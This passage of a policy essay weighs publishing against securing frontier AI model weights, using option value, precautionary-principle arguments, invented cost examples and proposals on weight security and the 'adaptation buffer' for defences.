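The signers' point about breaches is a good reason to secure closed models but a weaker reason to publish them, because publishing a model guarantees attackers access that they might otherwise get only through a breach, although it gives defenders access too. The underlying disagreement is about how much harm released weights would do, and the fact that a release can't be undone doesn't resolve it.

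### The value of waiting to learn

Economists can put a value on keeping a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much people will value it later. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with two periods. The owner can develop the land in the first period or wait, and learns its true value at the start of the second. Development can't be undone, so only an owner who waited still has a choice then. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a rainforest, which is almost impossible to bring back once loggers have cleared it.

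Someone who ignores the chance to learn will therefore undervalue waiting. The amount they miss is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible act. It exists even for a decision-maker who is not particularly averse to risk.

An invented example shows how this works for weights. Suppose publishing a model now would bring benefits of 20. If continuity holds, the model stays useful to criminals for years and does harm of 60. If displacement comes, the new systems bring better defences and the old model does no harm. The developer puts the chance of continuity at 0.3, so publishing now is worth

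20 − 0.3 × 60 = 2

A developer that had to choose once and for all would publish, because 2 is better than nothing. Now suppose it can wait a year and learn which forecast is right. If continuity holds, it keeps the weights secret and gets nothing. If displacement is coming, it publishes and gets 15, because users have lost a year. Waiting is worth

0.7 × 15 = 10.5

So the developer should wait, even though it thinks displacement is likely and expects publication to do more good than harm. Publishing immediately would be better only if the chance of continuity were below 11%.

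The whole 10.5 comes from what the developer could learn during the year. If it learned nothing, publishing at the end of the year would be worth 15 − 18 = −3, so it would keep the weights secret and end up with nothing. But a one-in-five chance of getting a clear answer is enough to make waiting slightly better than publishing now.

### Answers that come too late

A year is unlikely to settle whether a new AI paradigm is coming. If a new architecture has about a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, a year without one is weak evidence that none is coming.

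Meanwhile, the benefit of publishing fades as other free models catch up. If it fades exponentially at a rate of 2 a year, near the middle of the range that fits the measured lags, a benefit of 20 shrinks to 2.7 in a year. Waiting is then worth 1.9, slightly less than publishing at once, even if the answer arrives on time. If the answer comes after free models have caught up, the developer's decision to publish or not makes almost no difference.

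A short delay can still be worthwhile for a particular model, but for other reasons. Within weeks or months, while the findings still matter, testers can learn whether the model helps with hacking or pathogens, and software makers can fix the flaws it finds in their products.

The paradigm forecast will take years to settle, so it matters more for a company's ongoing ability to protect its models than for protecting any one model. A 2026 model will be obsolete by 2030, so a company will still have a choice to make when the forecast is settled only if it can secure whichever model it has by then.

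Spending on protection can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that a buyer can't easily recover the money spent on equipment built for one use, such as a fishing fleet, by converting it to another. A security chip designed around today's models could turn out to be that kind of investment. This favours starting with measures that suit any kind of system, such as vetting staff and limiting who can reach the weights.

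### Precaution without probabilities

The calculation above requires a probability of continuity, and nobody has a reliable one. Precautionary principles are meant for decisions made under this kind of uncertainty. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage, though it doesn't specify which measures to take.

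Stronger versions of the precautionary principle demand action against any activity that might do serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks such versions give no guidance. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls the strong principle "literally paralyzing", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Publishing a frontier model might help a terrorist, withholding it might leave a hospital's security staff without a tool they need, and strict security might delay research that would have saved lives. Someone who had to avoid every possible serious harm could not do any of these things.

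Sunstein supports precaution in some cases. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, which is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning. For possible catastrophes, he supports special precautions against the worst case.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner also concentrates on the worst case, but only under strict conditions. He starts from a decision rule called maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The rule is too cautious to use everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the 15 is 99% likely.

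Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
- The rejected options could have unacceptable results.
- Those results are realistic.

Most open models do not meet these conditions. Start-ups and universities care a good deal about what they gain from free models, and the worst realistic result is often bearable. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus might meet all four. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this threat is realistic enough that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Someone following Gardiner would keep that model's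 weights secret and not restrict most other models.

Maximin is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on preventing theft. A developer controls whether it publishes, but security only lowers the chance of theft. If the best thieves might still get in, the worst case with security is a theft plus the cost of the security, which is worse than a theft alone. Maximin would therefore rule out the spending, which is absurd when the security would stop most attackers. A developer needs at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend.

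Steel also objects, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, that Gardiner's version offers little help with hard cases, because its conditions make the decision so easy that several competing rules would give the same answer. The publishing example is easy in this sense. Publishing now could lose 40, while waiting can't end below zero, so maximin also favours waiting. So does minimax regret, which compares how far each option might fall short of the best choice in hindsight. The largest possible shortfall is 40 for publishing now and 5 for waiting.

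Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts lost benefits. Waiting and never publishing have the same worst case, so maximin ranks them equally. But never publishing could forgo the full benefit of 20, so minimax regret favours waiting.

### Steel's proportionality

Steel's version of the precautionary principle starts from the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason to do nothing about a serious threat. To apply it, a decision-maker specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is enough, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also give a reason to reject it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet this test.

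The rule "if an act could possibly lead to a catastrophe, don't do it" can't justify either publishing a frontier model or keeping it secret. It is inconsistent because it forbids both. Publishing could possibly lead to a catastrophe, and so could secrecy, for instance by leaving defenders without the model when they need it.

Under a better, narrower rule, the developer should keep a model's weights secret until defences are ready if tests show that the model would help amateurs cause mass deaths, and if no free model gives the same help. This rule would count against secrecy only if there were similar evidence that the delay would cause mass deaths.

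Efficiency then favours the mildest measure that would work. For a model that can hack, that might be delaying release for a few weeks while security partners use it, as Z.ai arranged for GLM-5.3. A model that helps with pathogens may need a much longer delay. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Against theft, a developer would choose the cheapest security level likely to stop the people who would gain most from it. Level 3 might be enough if they are criminals, but a model that can speed up a rival state's research would need a higher level.

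Under Steel's approach, an uncertain prediction that a new kind of system may soon make a dangerous model's weights worthless also doesn't justify leaving them unguarded today. The forecast can reasonably affect judgments about which of two adequate precautions is cheaper, for instance when one would work only on today's chips.

A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he leaves "catastrophic" and "irreversible" vague, and notes that in practice he treats damage as irreversible if recovery takes a long time. Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, but people can repair much of the damage if the weights are used for hacking. Deaths from an engineered virus would be permanent. Precaution should therefore depend mainly on whether people could recover from the resulting harm.

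### What protection costs

Keeping a model secret and securing it against theft have different drawbacks. Secrecy deprives people of the benefits of openness. If a company has already decided not to publish a model, stronger security takes nothing more from people who use open models. Slower research, however, is mostly a drawback of the added security.

The signers of the July letter say openness lets organisations build on an advanced model without training one, paying frontier prices for every task, or depending on one supplier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restrictions without other safeguards can push people towards poorly governed or less transparent systems, and make poorer countries more dependent on a few owners of infrastructure. If so, a country that restricts open models might lose their benefits without making anyone much safer.

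Secrecy also reduces outside checks. Researchers can test a closed model's answers, but they usually can't examine its internals or retrain it to see what changes. A company can invite evaluators in, but it decides what they may see and publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research speed.

Strict security slows research because researchers wait for approvals, work on isolated machines and know less about what colleagues are doing. Suppose a developer is 120 days ahead of a possible thief, and a theft would wipe out that lead. Security that cuts the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points saves 12 days of lead a year on average. If the same security slows research by 5%, the developer loses about 18 days a year. The security protects more lead than it loses only if it slows research by less than about 3%. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out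 the harm a thief could do with the model, which may be the main reason for the security.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. The letter's signers warn that relying on a few closed models leaves a few providers in control of critical technology. But theft can give power to those who would misuse it. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for repression or permanent military superiority.

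Trying to control everyone's models would take far more effort than securing one company's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that enforcing limits on nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Model weights have no such bottleneck once they are public, because anyone can copy them.

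### Building before the forecast is settled

If developers put off these costs until the paradigm forecast settles and they know that strong protection is necessary, they will then need several more years to build the highest levels of security. In 2024 RAND wrote that if AI improved rapidly, sufficient security would require investments "starting today", and the task force behind the draft Level 5 standard is still aiming for 2028 or 2029.

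Starting early lets a company choose strong security later, because construction takes years that it can't recover if it waits. Option value therefore favors starting early here, though it usually favors waiting before doing something irreversible.

A company can start without paying for everything. Suppose preparation costs $100 million now, and finishing the work and switching the security on costs another $400 million later. The security would be worth $1 billion if the company's models turn out to be a top target for states, and nothing otherwise. The chance of that is 50%, and without preparation the security would come too late. Building everything now costs $500 million and has an expected benefit of $500 million, so on average the company gains nothing. Preparing now and deciding later is worth

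0.5 × ($1,000 million − $400 million) − $100 million = $200 million

Preparation is worthwhile if the chance is above about 17%. The Level 5 task force also wants developers to prepare first and switch on the highest level only if they need it. Most of the preparation would still be useful if the paradigm changes.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Preparing in stages reduces the risk of acting too early but doesn't remove it. For instance, a company that commits to isolated networks now could spend heavily on a design it later abandons.

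### What the extra time is for

Protection mostly gains time, because free models eventually catch up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner explains how to use that time. She opposes trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI from spreading, because any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap to match. A government can track the few developers at the frontier, but it can't keep AI that could help a beginner hack a power grid away from everyone for long without increasingly intrusive surveillance.

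Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, she suggests helping operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, her examples include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

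If a thief keeps stolen weights private, defenders still have time to prepare before others have the same capabilities, but publishing the weights ends that buffer at once.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a model, which securing its weights helps them do, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. Toner cites trials that measure how much a model helps people with tasks involved in making biological weapons. OpenAI had already reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that danger had begun.

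Early warning matters most in biology. Open models usually catch up with frontier models within about a year, while Amodei expects defences against a weaponised virus to take several years. Even perfect security for one model wouldn't give defenders enough time if they started only when the model was finished.

Most of these defences would also work whichever paradigm becomes dominant. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer's advice came from a transformer or from something new. A government unsure about the next paradigm can therefore spend on such defences with more confidence than on protecting a particular kind of model. But a new paradigm could shorten the buffer, and there might be hardly any warning if Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would look unimpressive until it was nearly complete.

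Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail, for example if several threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes models that are already freely available much better at hacking. She is less confident about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply similar reasoning to governments. They see a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, and competent institutions take years to build. They therefore want governments to avoid strict rules for now while preparing to act, for example by requiring companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers and hiring experts.

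The plan includes securing weights and algorithmic secrets because the government no longer controls the decision once they are stolen. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary security standards. They suggest making these standards a condition of federal grants and contracts. The government could also share intelligence about foreign spies and its long experience of running security clearances.

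Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on such preparations. They argue that so much is at stake that the spending would be justified even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. That argument could support nearly any measure with a small chance of helping, including measures that compete for the same engineers, but they restrict it by treating lost innovation as a serious drawback. Writing standards and preparing buildings are still justified under that restriction. Switching on Level 5 security slows research, so it needs a separate justification.

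Employees of the AI companies made a related request on 28 July 2026. According to Willison, 1,324 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments could then choose whether to use those tools.

Because governments could abuse new powers, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, but they consider measures such as better laboratory security unlikely to be abused. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, supports all their recommendations but is less sure about the risk of abuse. He warns in *Import AI 456* that a sufficiently motivated government can turn an authority into something more forceful than its drafters imagined.

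Winter and Bullock also want rules that regulators can update quickly, which would help if the paradigm changed. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but they argue that it would have been more or less obsolete within months if it had become law, because DeepSeek released a leading model after a final training run that apparently cost far less. A security rule based on training cost or file size would have the same weakness if the next kind of system were cheap to train or small, while a rule based on what a model can do in tests would still apply.
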